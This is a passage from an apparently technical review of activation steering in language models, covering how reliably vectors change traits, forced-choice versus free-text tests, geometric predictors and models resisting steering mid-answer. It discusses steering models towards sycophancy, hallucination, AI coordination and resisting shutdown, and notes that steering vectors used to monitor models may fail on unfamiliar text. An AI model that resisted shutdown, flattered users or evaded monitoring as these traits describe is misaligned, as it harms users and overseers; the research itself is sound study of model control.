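### The same vector on another task

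Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them to write 125 summaries and 100 emails. The strength of many traits changed considerably, and more traits weakened in summaries than in emails. The researchers suggest that a personal style is less natural in summaries, which are usually impersonal.

Second-person narrative and header structure transferred badly to summaries in both models. Tweet style, one of the worst traits on the original questions, became much stronger in both. Summaries are already short, so they may resemble tweets even without steering. Without unsteered scores for the summaries, the increase could come from a higher baseline rather than a stronger effect of the vector.

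GPT-4.1-mini rated the original answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A stricter judge or a differently worded rubric could make a trait seem to transfer badly. The results show that success on one set of questions doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to the task and how much to the judge.

### How much the category predicts

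After accounting for baseline scores and coherence, there is little evidence that whether a trait is a disposition, a writing style or an identity predicts how much steering will change it. The clearest difference is that steering towards a public figure worked much less well, on average, than prompting for one, though the steering strengths used for the averages are not stated. Because this compares steering with prompting, steering may still have produced a large gain over the unsteered model. The high score for personality could mostly reflect the model's baseline, and the 60-point increase for hallucination could partly reflect a loss of coherence.

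How specific the target is may matter more than its category. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests language features, sentiment and personality at three levels of detail: what the model should express, how it should express it, and the exact form this should take in the text. Control often got worse at the finer levels. This would fit the poor results for public figures, who combine a manner of speaking, a profession, a biography and a personality, and the contrast between capitals for emphasis and rhyme, since only rhyme restricts the model's choice of words.

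Any ranking of categories from a single model is also provisional. *Steering off Course* tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and the methods' effectiveness varied substantially between models. Bas and Novak steered one model at one layer, and they acknowledge that larger models or other layers might improve results for the categories that did badly.

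## Forced-choice tests and their transfer to free answers

Two-option questions scored by logit difference avoid the ambiguity of a limited scale. They also give a separate result for each question, so researchers can see whether a vector works on most inputs or only on average.

### Inputs on which the vector backfires

Tan and colleagues were the first to study how much steering varies between inputs. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly written by a language model to test another model's persona or its attitude to AI risks. The topics included openness, narcissism, interest in music, religious belief and the desire for power. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21. They then calculated steerability, the slope of the logit difference against the steering coefficient, for single questions and whole sets.

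Steerability varied widely within every set. For corrigibility, most questions clustered around a high value. For myopic reward, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later, the questions formed two separate clusters and the typical value was low. Some questions had a negative slope, which means the vector made the trait-matching answer less likely. Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable. In several sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, and many behaviours could hardly be steered.

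A ceiling effect can't explain these failures, because the logit difference has no upper limit. Even on a scale with an upper limit, a ceiling would only flatten the slope, not make it negative.

Tan and colleagues also tested two other explanations. They searched again for the best layer on the sets that steered worst, and it stayed the same for almost all of them. They then recalculated the slopes over other ranges of coefficients, and the overall pattern held. Saturation in later layers should flatten the slope more at larger coefficients, so it is an unlikely cause.

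### A preference for one letter

The answer format accounts for part of the variation. For some behaviours, such as corrigibility, the vector worked better when the answer that matched the behaviour was option B, and for others when it was option A. Many of the persona questions had "Yes" and "No" as options, and on these the vectors tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes".

A simple formula shows how such a bias can turn half of the inputs against the vector. Let $t$ be the vector's effect on the trait and $c$ its effect on the preference for B over A. The steerability on question $i$ is then

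$$s_i = t + c\,z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the matching answer is B and −1 if it is A. With $t = 1$ and $c = 2$, steerability is 3 on the first kind of question and −1 on the second. Half of the inputs are anti-steerable even though the vector does carry the trait. With $t = 0$, half of them are anti-steerable again, but this time the vector carries only a letter preference. The average tells the two cases apart, because the bias cancels out when each letter is correct equally often.

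Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the examples they extracted the vectors from, but the bias appeared anyway. Balancing removes any constant difference between the activations for "A" and "B" from the vector, but later layers can still turn what remains into a preference for one letter. Correcting for the model's usual preference doesn't help either, because the correction shifts the logit difference equally at every coefficient and leaves the slope unchanged.

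The letter and the Yes/No wording explained much of the variation in some sets and little in others. They also can't explain why a behaviour's average steerability is low, because their effects cancel out in the average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for the remaining causes in the geometry of the activations.

Two other papers report vectors that have the opposite of the intended effect. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. The paper attributes this to a small part of the vector, typically 1–5% of its squared length, which lies along directions to which the model's behaviour is extremely sensitive. Zeng and colleagues averaged gains over layers in their survey. If signs often flip between layers, this averaging could make a trait look unresponsive when it responds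 strongly but in different directions at different layers. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that reliably identify a concept but suppress it when added.

### Is the trait or the question set to blame?

The 40 datasets ranked similarly in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues also found high correlations with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. But each dataset combines a trait with particular questions, and every model answered the same questions. Poor questions would produce the same correlation as traits that all the models represent badly.

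Myopic reward fits neither explanation well. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a later forced-choice test on a version of the same question set. Steering raised the share of short-sighted choices from 24% to 98% in Gemma-2-9B-IT and from 34% to 92% in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the answers had to change, so the vector couldn't have backfired on half of the inputs. Hundia and colleagues searched 22 layers for each behaviour and used coefficients of up to 10, while Tan and colleagues stopped at 1.5. Newer models, stronger steering or a better choice of layer can evidently overcome what looked like a fault of the dataset.

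Tan and colleagues also extracted a vector under a neutral system prompt and applied it when the user or system prompt called for the trait or its opposite. Sets that steered well in the neutral setting usually still did, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. When the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, the vectors transferred somewhat less well, and the vectors extracted under the neutral and new prompts were less similar. Tan and colleagues see this as a problem because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

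### Steering under a limit on lost accuracy

A steering vector may change a trait only at strengths that also damage the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how much vectors can change behaviour when those strengths are excluded. Raj tested seven behaviours (sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AIs) in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. His measure is the probability that the model, given only two options, chooses the answer that matches the behaviour, so it cannot exceed 1.

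For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect. He then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 and kept the one with the largest gain among those that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy. The limits were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A coefficient met a limit if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within it on each of three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

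This procedure selected 109 different settings with a non-zero coefficient. On average, they moved the probability of the matching answer 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. The average was 12.5 points on the questions used for selection, so the gains did not come from choosing settings that happened to do well on those questions. From a baseline of 50%, a gain of this size is about half a logit, much less than the 2 logits in the earlier examples. Llama 2 and Mistral gained about 16 or 17 points, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 about 8 or 9.

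With the 1-point limit, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable setting other than leaving the model unsteered. Of the other 24, all but one still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With the 3-point limit, 55 combinations had a usable setting and 40 passed both tests. Raising the limit to 5 points added only 3 more.

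The result for the 1-point limit is weaker evidence of damage than it seems, because a vector can fail the test without lowering accuracy. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends to about 1.2 points below zero, so the vector fails. Raj acknowledges that uncertainty from the limited number of questions may explain part of the low success rate.

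Passing the test doesn't rule out damage elsewhere. The settings chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 10 points on average. That estimate comes from only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The vectors also changed behaviours other than their targets, usually by a few percentage points or less.

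### Controls with other vectors

Raj compared every setting with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each. The first kind were random vectors of the same length as the real vector. The second kind were extracted from the examples after randomly swapping their trait-matching and opposite answers. The third kind were random vectors scaled to change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three kinds had average gains close to zero.

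These averages are weak evidence on their own, because controls that push strongly in opposite directions would also average out to zero. Raj checked how often the real vector outperformed nearly all of its controls. It did so in about 96% of settings against random vectors of equal length, 84% against those matched for their effect on output, and 72.5% against the vectors with swapped labels. The last figure was only 53% in Llama 3.1. The swapped-label comparison is the hardest to interpret, because random swapping can leave some of the trait in the vector by chance.

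The survey of 53 traits had no such controls. Raj's results make it unlikely that steering changes forced choices merely by disturbing the model, but he didn't run the controls on free answers.

### Sycophancy falls more easily than it rises

In Raj's separate tests of sycophancy, steering away from the trait had a larger average effect than steering towards it. The questions concern either politics or research on language processing, and he extracted a vector for each topic. Averaged over both topics and all four models, steering away from sycophancy lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer by about 7 percentage points, while steering towards it raised the probability by about 1 point. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 on the research questions, where steering away lowered the probability by 26 points and steering towards raised it by 2.

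A high baseline would make steering lower sycophancy more than it raises it. Unsteered Llama 3.1 chose the sycophantic answer 86% of the time in the forced-choice test by Hundia and colleagues. If it started near that level in Raj's test, the 26-point fall would correspond to about 1.4 logits, and an equal push upwards would add about 10 points. The observed gain was only 2 points, so the high baseline probably explains only part of the difference between the fall and the gain. The accuracy limit may also have permitted a stronger push in one direction than in the other.

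### The same vectors in free answers

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on open questions, using 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. He had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the answers from 0 to 4 without telling it which model had written them or how he had steered that model.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
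| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Raj's steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Refusal fell when he steered against it but didn't rise when he steered towards it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way he steered.

The result for refusal doesn't look like a simple ceiling effect. The unsteered score was 2.62, which is 1.38 points below the maximum. If we again treat the scores as probabilities, the fall to 2.25 under downward steering corresponds to about 0.4 logits. An equal push upwards would have raised the score to about 2.95, but upward steering lowered it to 2.51.

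A ceiling could still affect individual prompts. If the models completely refused about two thirds of the requests and fully answered the rest, the average would also be close to 2.62, and most scores could not rise. Even then, the vector would have failed to produce refusals on the remaining third, where scores had plenty of room to rise. Scores for each prompt could show whether the responses were split this way.

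For hallucination, the vectors did work in another forced-choice test. Raj applied the same settings to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the probabilities moved as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and steering direction. The vectors could make a model less likely to choose a false statement, but they didn't make it invent less in its own answers. Steering in either direction may disturb the model and cause some errors, which may hide a small effect on the trait. The increase was only 0.22 points, so chance may also have contributed.

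Raj removed 12 of the 288 groups of matched answers because each contained an answer that never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven from steering against refusal and five from steering towards hallucination. Those two conditions lost between a fifth and a third of their prompts, so their averages cover only the prompts on which the model remained stable.

### Traits that respond in one format only

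The mismatch already appears in the paper that introduced this way of building vectors. Panickssery and colleagues applied the same vectors to both formats in Llama 2 7B Chat, at the same layer and with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. The forced-choice figures below are probabilities, and GPT-4 rated the free answers from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | Forced choice (−1 / 0 / +1) | Free answers (−1 / 0 / +1) |
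|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

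Steering had a strong effect on refusal in forced-choice tests but none in free answers. The free-answer score was near the middle of the scale and reversing the vector didn't lower it, so a ceiling on the average score can't be the cause. By contrast, steering towards myopic reward or sycophancy slightly lowered the probability of the matching answer letter in forced choice but more than doubled the free-answer score.

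Tan and colleagues found low steerability for myopic reward in this same model and layer. Their result therefore applies to the model's choice between two letters, and steering could still change the trait itself. For every behaviour except sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues made the open questions by removing the options from forced-choice questions, so different subject matter can't explain why the two formats gave different results.

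### Vectors built for free answers

Raj and Panickssery and colleagues extracted their vectors from answers to two-option questions, so a vector that fails in free text may fail because it came from those answers. Hundia and colleagues instead built a separate vector for each format. For free text, they used whole answers written under opposed system prompts, much as Zeng and colleagues did. The table gives Hundia and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer and coefficient. The forced-choice score is the share of matching answers, and the free-text score is a judge's rating, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

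| Behaviour | Forced choice, unsteered | Forced choice, steered | Free text, unsteered | Free text, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Corrigibility | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Hallucination | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Sycophancy | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Hallucination in free text rose almost to the top of the scale in one of the models Raj had tested, so the trait doesn't always resist steering. Hundia and colleagues required at least 29 of 32 answers to be fluent, so the judge wasn't simply mistaking nonsense for invention. But they also allowed larger coefficients and set no limit on lost accuracy. Nobody has tested how much of the improvement comes from the source of the vector and how much from stronger steering.

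Sycophancy gained 2 points in forced choice and 50 in free text. By the cut-offs in the survey of 53 traits, it would probably count as natural in the first format and steerable in the second. However, the example questions that Hundia and colleagues give for the two formats also differ in content. In the forced-choice example, a user complains that private firms have too much influence on language research and asks whether the model agrees, which an honest model might well do. In the free-text example, the user claims that people who take vitamins don't need exercise, which an honest model should dispute. The high baseline in forced choice may partly reflect opinions that the model would express to anyone.

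Survival instinct is missing from the table because the name seems to cover opposite behaviours. In the forced-choice example, answering "Yes" to being unplugged counts as showing a survival instinct. In free text, Hundia and colleagues gave high scores for resisting shutdown. Unsteered Gemma scored 0.68 on the forced-choice test and 0.12 in free text, which is consistent with the two scores running in opposite directions. Panickssery and colleagues gave their highest free-text scores for comfort with being shut down, so their "survival instinct" vector appears to make the model more willing to accept shutdown.

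### What a choice between letters leaves out

Tan and colleagues justify using forced choice partly by how models continue after choosing a letter. Panickssery and colleagues had shown that Llama 2, once it had given a sycophantic answer, went on to argue for it. The choice of letter is therefore connected to the text that follows, but the model might not have taken the same position if nobody had offered it. In a forced choice, someone has already written both answers, and the vector only has to shift the model's preference between them. In a free answer, the model has to produce the behaviour and keep it up over many sentences.

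The format also hides answers that choose neither option. When Hundia and colleagues asked unsteered Gemma about immediate and delayed rewards, its most likely next token was sometimes "As", probably the start of "As a language model". The logit difference between A and B does not count that response. A model that would normally decline to state a preference still gets a baseline score for the trait, and steering may appear to change the preference when it mainly makes the model more likely to state one.

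Forced-choice tests can expose a ceiling effect and help to show why a vector failed. If the slope is positive for one letter and negative for the other, the format is interfering. If the slope is flat for both letters, at several layers and over a wide range of coefficients, the vector does not affect that decision. But none of these results establishes how the model will behave in conversation, as the cases of myopic reward and refusal in Llama 2 show.

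Forced-choice results may also fail to carry over to free text when researchers use a vector to detect a trait instead of changing it. Hundia and colleagues projected steered answers onto the vector to check whether each one showed the intended behaviour. This worked almost perfectly in forced choice for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination, but its accuracy in free text varied widely between behaviours and models. Subbiah and colleagues warn that a vector used to monitor models or screen training data may be reliable only on text that resembles the examples it came from.

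## Predicting steerability from the geometry of activations

Testing a steering vector across many layers and coefficients takes hours. The geometry of the activations used to compute the vector may predict, before any steering is done, whether it will work. It may also help explain why a vector fails.

### Agreement and separation

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about personality and attitudes. They built their vectors as Panickssery and colleagues did, from pairs of prompts with opposite answers appended, using activations at layer 13. Each steering vector $v$ is the average of 250 differences $\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$.

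One possible predictor is how well the differences agree in direction. Cosine similarity measures this. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity to the steering vector is

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot v}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The other predictor is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the vector, compared with how much each group spreads out:

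$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2+s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average projections of the two groups onto the vector, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations.

Sets with higher values of either measure had larger gains in logit difference and fewer anti-steerable inputs. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

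### How differences cancel in the average

Suppose traits P and Q have two examples each. The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1) for P, and (1, 2) and (1, −2) for Q. All four have the same length, but the second entries cancel when averaged, so the steering vector is (2, 0) for P and (1, 0) for Q. Q's steering vector is half as long as P's, and the cosine $c$ is 0.89 for P and 0.45 for Q.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found this cancellation in the same model and question sets. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a set have the same length, this ratio is $1/c$, so the cosines would be about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

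Part of the link between agreement and steerability comes from the vector's length. A coefficient of 1 adds the vector at its own length, so a vector shortened by cancellation has less effect. The shorter length can't easily explain why sets with low agreement also have more anti-steerable inputs, since shortening a vector shouldn't reverse its effect.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a vector is bad, either. The cosine for Q is 0.45 whatever the second entry in the example represents. If that entry represents whether the matching answer was A or B, averaging removes an irrelevant difference and leaves a clean trait direction, but if it distinguishes two forms of the behaviour, averaging removes a difference that matters.

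### Seven kinds of prompt

Braun and colleagues also extracted vectors using seven kinds of prompt, each a different combination of an appended answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The vectors from all seven raised the logit difference on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs, and no kind of prompt was clearly best. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour from different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

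Behaviours that steered badly with one kind of prompt tended to steer badly with the others. The thesis concludes that the main problem is how the model represents a behaviour, which better examples can't fix. Steering adds one fixed vector, but some behaviours may need a change that depends on the starting activation. The lengths of the activation differences varied by similar proportions in every set, so the thesis attributes poor steering to disagreement in their directions rather than to their lengths.

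Two of its other results weaken this conclusion. Success on individual inputs was much less consistent across prompts than success on whole sets, and for some pairs of vectors it was negatively correlated. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends partly on the vector.

When prompts included instructions but no appended answer, ten pairs were enough in most sets to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. The differences from individual pairs agreed much better than with appended answers alone, but steering didn't improve. This is probably because an identical instruction in every prompt adds a similar component to every difference, whether or not that component represents the trait. Agreement may therefore help to compare traits extracted in the same way, but it is a poor guide to which method is best.

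The thesis also reports that a trained linear classifier could fully separate the two groups even in sets where they overlapped along the steering vector. This does not show that a better direction exists, because the classifier was separating the same 1,000 activations it had been trained on. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with that many, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of that size, including randomly chosen ones.

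### A test in six models

A broader study supports the link between geometry and steerability. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across combinations of question set and layer, its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. Directional agreement did nearly as well, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.82.

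The correlation was still 0.74 with average differences between question sets removed, so the ratio may also help a researcher choose a layer. Some of the correlation could again reflect vector length, which appears in the ratio and also affects how much a given coefficient changes the activations.

Bhattarai and Alhanai investigated what the ratio measures by generating artificial activations with a known trait direction and many irrelevant features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction. Good separation may therefore predict steering because it shows that the averaging has found the right direction. But every simulated trait had one true direction, so the simulation can't show that real traits have one.

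### The null result for 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak looked for a similar relationship across their 50 behaviours and found none. The correlation between separation and the average trait score under steering was −0.045 (p = 0.76). The 95% confidence interval, about −0.32 to 0.24, excludes a correlation like the one in the six-model study.

It isn't clear which measure of separation they correlated with steered trait scores. They describe separation as the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, but their list of analyses refers to the difference in trait scores between those examples. The regression results suggest they used trait scores. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so their correlation and slope of −0.055 imply that separation varied about 0.8 times as much as the steered trait scores. That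 would be unsurprising if both were measured on the same 100-point scale, but a coincidence if separation were a distance between activations. If they did use trait scores, they tested whether better examples of a trait yield better vectors, not whether geometry predicts steering.

Even if Bas and Novak measured a distance between activations, it would differ from the measures above, because they don't mention dividing by the spread. Suppose two behaviours have the same distance between their group averages, 10 units along each behaviour's vector. If the standard deviation within groups is 2 for the first behaviour and 20 for the second, $d'$ is 5 for the first, whose groups hardly overlap, and 0.5 for the second, whose groups overlap heavily.

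The studies also measured different outcomes. A trait score in free text includes the baseline and can fall when strong steering damages the answer, while the other studies measured changes in logit difference. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other.

Mixing very different behaviours can also hide a real relationship. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tried to predict how well simple factual concepts, such as continents, can be steered. Its measure applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the correct word ranked first. The correlation between this measure and steerability was only 0.18 across groups of prompts with different formats and numbers of possible answers, but between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models across 24 groups with matched formats. Bas and Novak's behaviours range from double spacing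 to Marie Curie, so their results may have the same problem. None of these studies tested directional agreement or $d'$ against judge scores for free text, so it remains open whether these measures predict steering in free text.

### The same targets with vectors from different sources

In free text, the choice of activations matters far more than Braun's results with seven prompts suggest. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards everyday concepts (such as coffee), personas and styles (such as flattery), refusal, and readable nonsense. They changed only the text they took activations from and the positions they recorded. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the target and remained readable.

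| Text used | Activation recorded | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Last token | 34% | 51% | 59% | 48% |
| Prompt | Average | 16% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 6% | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 23% | 53% | 52% | 43% |
| Answer | Last token | 8% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
| Answer | Average | 12% | 19% | 28% | 20% |

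Activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, worked more than twice as well on average as those from finished answers alone. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what the model is about to do from what the text already contains. An emoji-heavy style is easy to detect in a finished answer, but the activations that prepare the model to write emojis may be better for producing that style.

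They tested this explanation on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the task is complete once the answer appears. Vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that already included it. They then removed the component of the answer-based vectors along a direction found just before answers. Success with the averaged prompt-and-answer vectors fell from 52% to 31% in Gemma and from 53% to 33% in Qwen.

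Their choice of what to subtract also mattered. They wrote prompts that asked for the target, gave examples of it, and stopped partway through an answer, just before the target would appear. From each prompt's activation they subtracted the activation for the same unfinished answer without the request and examples. This raised the success of averaged vectors from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 60% to 86% in Gemma, compared with subtracting an ordinary negative example. A researcher who had tried only the weaker vectors could have mistaken some of their failures for the model's resistance to steering.

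The success rates are the highest found in a search over many layers and strengths, so they would probably be lower if the settings were fixed in advance. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, vectors from the end of the prompt still worked better than those from answers alone. But only seven of the 20 targets were personas or styles, and refusal counts as much in the averages as all eleven everyday concepts together.

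The survey of 53 traits averages activations over answers with the system prompt still in context. This is closest to the method in the fourth row of the table, which was the best in Qwen, so the survey probably didn't use an especially poor source for its vectors, though they could still have missed some traits. The nine traits that it labelled natural despite baselines apparently below 70 would be good candidates for a second attempt with vectors from the end of the prompt.

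The study of seven prompts also included activations from the end of the prompt, but they brought no clear advantage in that study. It used one layer, mostly one coefficient, and a choice between two answers. To change that choice, a vector only has to shift a preference, so the advantage of activations that prepare a whole answer may not appear.

### Prediction from the first few words

An average over training examples can't show which prompts a vector will fail on. Fan and colleagues predicted these failures by starting to steer and examining the first six tokens of the answer. Their data covered 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A language model labelled each answer as steered too little, successfully or too much.

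For each answer, they ran the same opening tokens through the model with and without the vector and compared the activations at several layers. A classifier trained on these comparisons had a macro-F1 score of about 0.8 for concepts seen in training and about 0.7 for new ones. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the three outcomes, and a perfect score is 1.

The first two tokens supplied over three quarters of the information that the classifier used. The direction in which steering moved the activations was more informative than the distance. The classifier recognised excessive steering best, and mistook 20–37% of cases of successful steering for steering that was too weak. It also received the steering strength and the length of the vector, so its score doesn't come entirely from the activations.

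With 20 attempts per prompt, this method achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search for a working steering strength while generating about 11% as many tokens. A trait is therefore less likely to look resistant only because the researcher tried too few strengths. However, the method can't identify a resistant trait before steering.

### What a failed direction implies

When steering fails, the easiest explanations to test are poor examples and activations taken from a poor position. If vectors computed from two halves of the examples point in different directions, the researcher needs more examples. If they agree but don't steer, activations from another position may work better. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses a stricter control, a vector optimised directly instead of computed from group averages. If this vector changes the trait on new questions, then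 adding a vector can change the trait, and the averaging was at fault. The optimised vector may not be the model's own representation of the trait, since different vectors can have the same effect.

A trait may also consist of several behaviours with different directions. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the best directions for corrigibility vary between activations and fall into clusters, so a single vector can only be a compromise between them. Yet corrigibility was among the easier behaviours to steer in several forced-choice tests, which suggests that a compromise can be good enough. A researcher could test this explanation by building a vector for each cluster and checking whether it works on questions from that cluster but fails on the others. This would only be informative if the clusters don't simply separate answers marked A from answers marked B. *On the Steering Dimensionality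 of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) suggests another test, which is to steer with more and more directions until control stops improving, to see whether the trait needs more than one.

If optimised vectors and combinations of directions both fail, but a prompt still brings out the trait, the model probably represents it in a form that adding a vector can't produce. This may be true only at certain layers. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, Billa used a small nonlinear network to recover more than 70% of the correct answers in every group of factual prompts, but steering there had no effect. Steering worked at later layers, where the model's own output step could decode some of the answers directly.

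## When the model works against the push

Sometimes a vector points the right way and the scale leaves plenty of room for the trait to rise, but the trait doesn't rise because something in the model or its prompt opposes the push. The opposition can begin before a vector exists, arise while the model is writing a steered answer, or come from the prompt.

### Refusing to write the examples

The usual extraction method needs answers that show the trait, but gpt-oss-20b refused to write any for "evil", even for ordinary questions such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Zeng and colleagues called the trait intractable because the standard method gave them no vector to test. The label is therefore based on how the model responds to written requests, not on how its activations respond to steering.

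Other models did yield a vector for "evil". Qwen3-8B had no intractable generic traits, and the vector from the pretrained OLMo-3 still worked after post-training. Later evidence showed that gpt-oss-20b also has a usable direction, and that some refusals then arose in the model's written reasoning.

Refusals may also explain the other intractable labels. In the quick screen that Zeng and colleagues propose, a trait counts as intractable only if the model refuses to write positive examples, and the screen's results matched the full test in all six remaining cases, one in Qwen3-8B and five in gpt-oss-20b. But they also plot steering gains for intractable traits, and measuring those gains requires a vector, so these refusals were probably partial. A partial refusal is likely to leave only a few mild examples, and a vector built from them may be too poor to show whether the trait resists steering.

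### Corrections in mid-answer

A model can also recover from steering while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the subject of body positions throughout its answer. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics. McKenzie and colleagues call such recoveries endogenous steering resistance.

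Their vectors came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx c + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $d_k$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_k$ is how strongly that direction is present. Almost all the $f_k$ are zero for any one activation. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and many latents activate on a recognisable subject, such as cooking terms. A researcher can steer towards the subject by adding a multiple of $d_k$, or remove it by subtracting $f_k d_k$.

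McKenzie and colleagues asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models 38 how-to questions, on subjects from adding fractions to folding a fitted sheet. They steered each model with randomly chosen latents, excluding those most active in its normal answers to the question. For each latent, they looked for the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. A judge model then split each answer at every explicit restart and scored the parts separately.

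Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. Each of the four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Since the only model that recovered at a noticeable rate was also the largest, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training.

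Even the 3.8% figure reflects favourable conditions. McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer partly because the behaviour was easier to see there. Recoveries also peaked in a narrow range of steering strengths, since weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering makes the text repetitive. But the count misses answers in which the model gradually returns to the question without saying so. The researchers tried a second judge to detect these recoveries, but left its scores out of their results because a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to answers the judge had rated 8 or higher.

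The source of the vector seems to matter little. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles, without an autoencoder, produced recoveries in 3.6% of 278 answers.

All these pushes steered the model towards irrelevant topics, not behavioural traits. Where the latents had labels, McKenzie and colleagues removed the more abstract latents, and their rating instructions treated conversational styles as abstract. They explain that models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal. A flattering answer can still address the question, so it gives the model less reason to start again than a paragraph about body positions does.

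Corrections at this rate would hardly affect a trait score. If 4% of answers scored as they would without steering, a gain of 40 points would shrink to about 38.

### What sets off a restart

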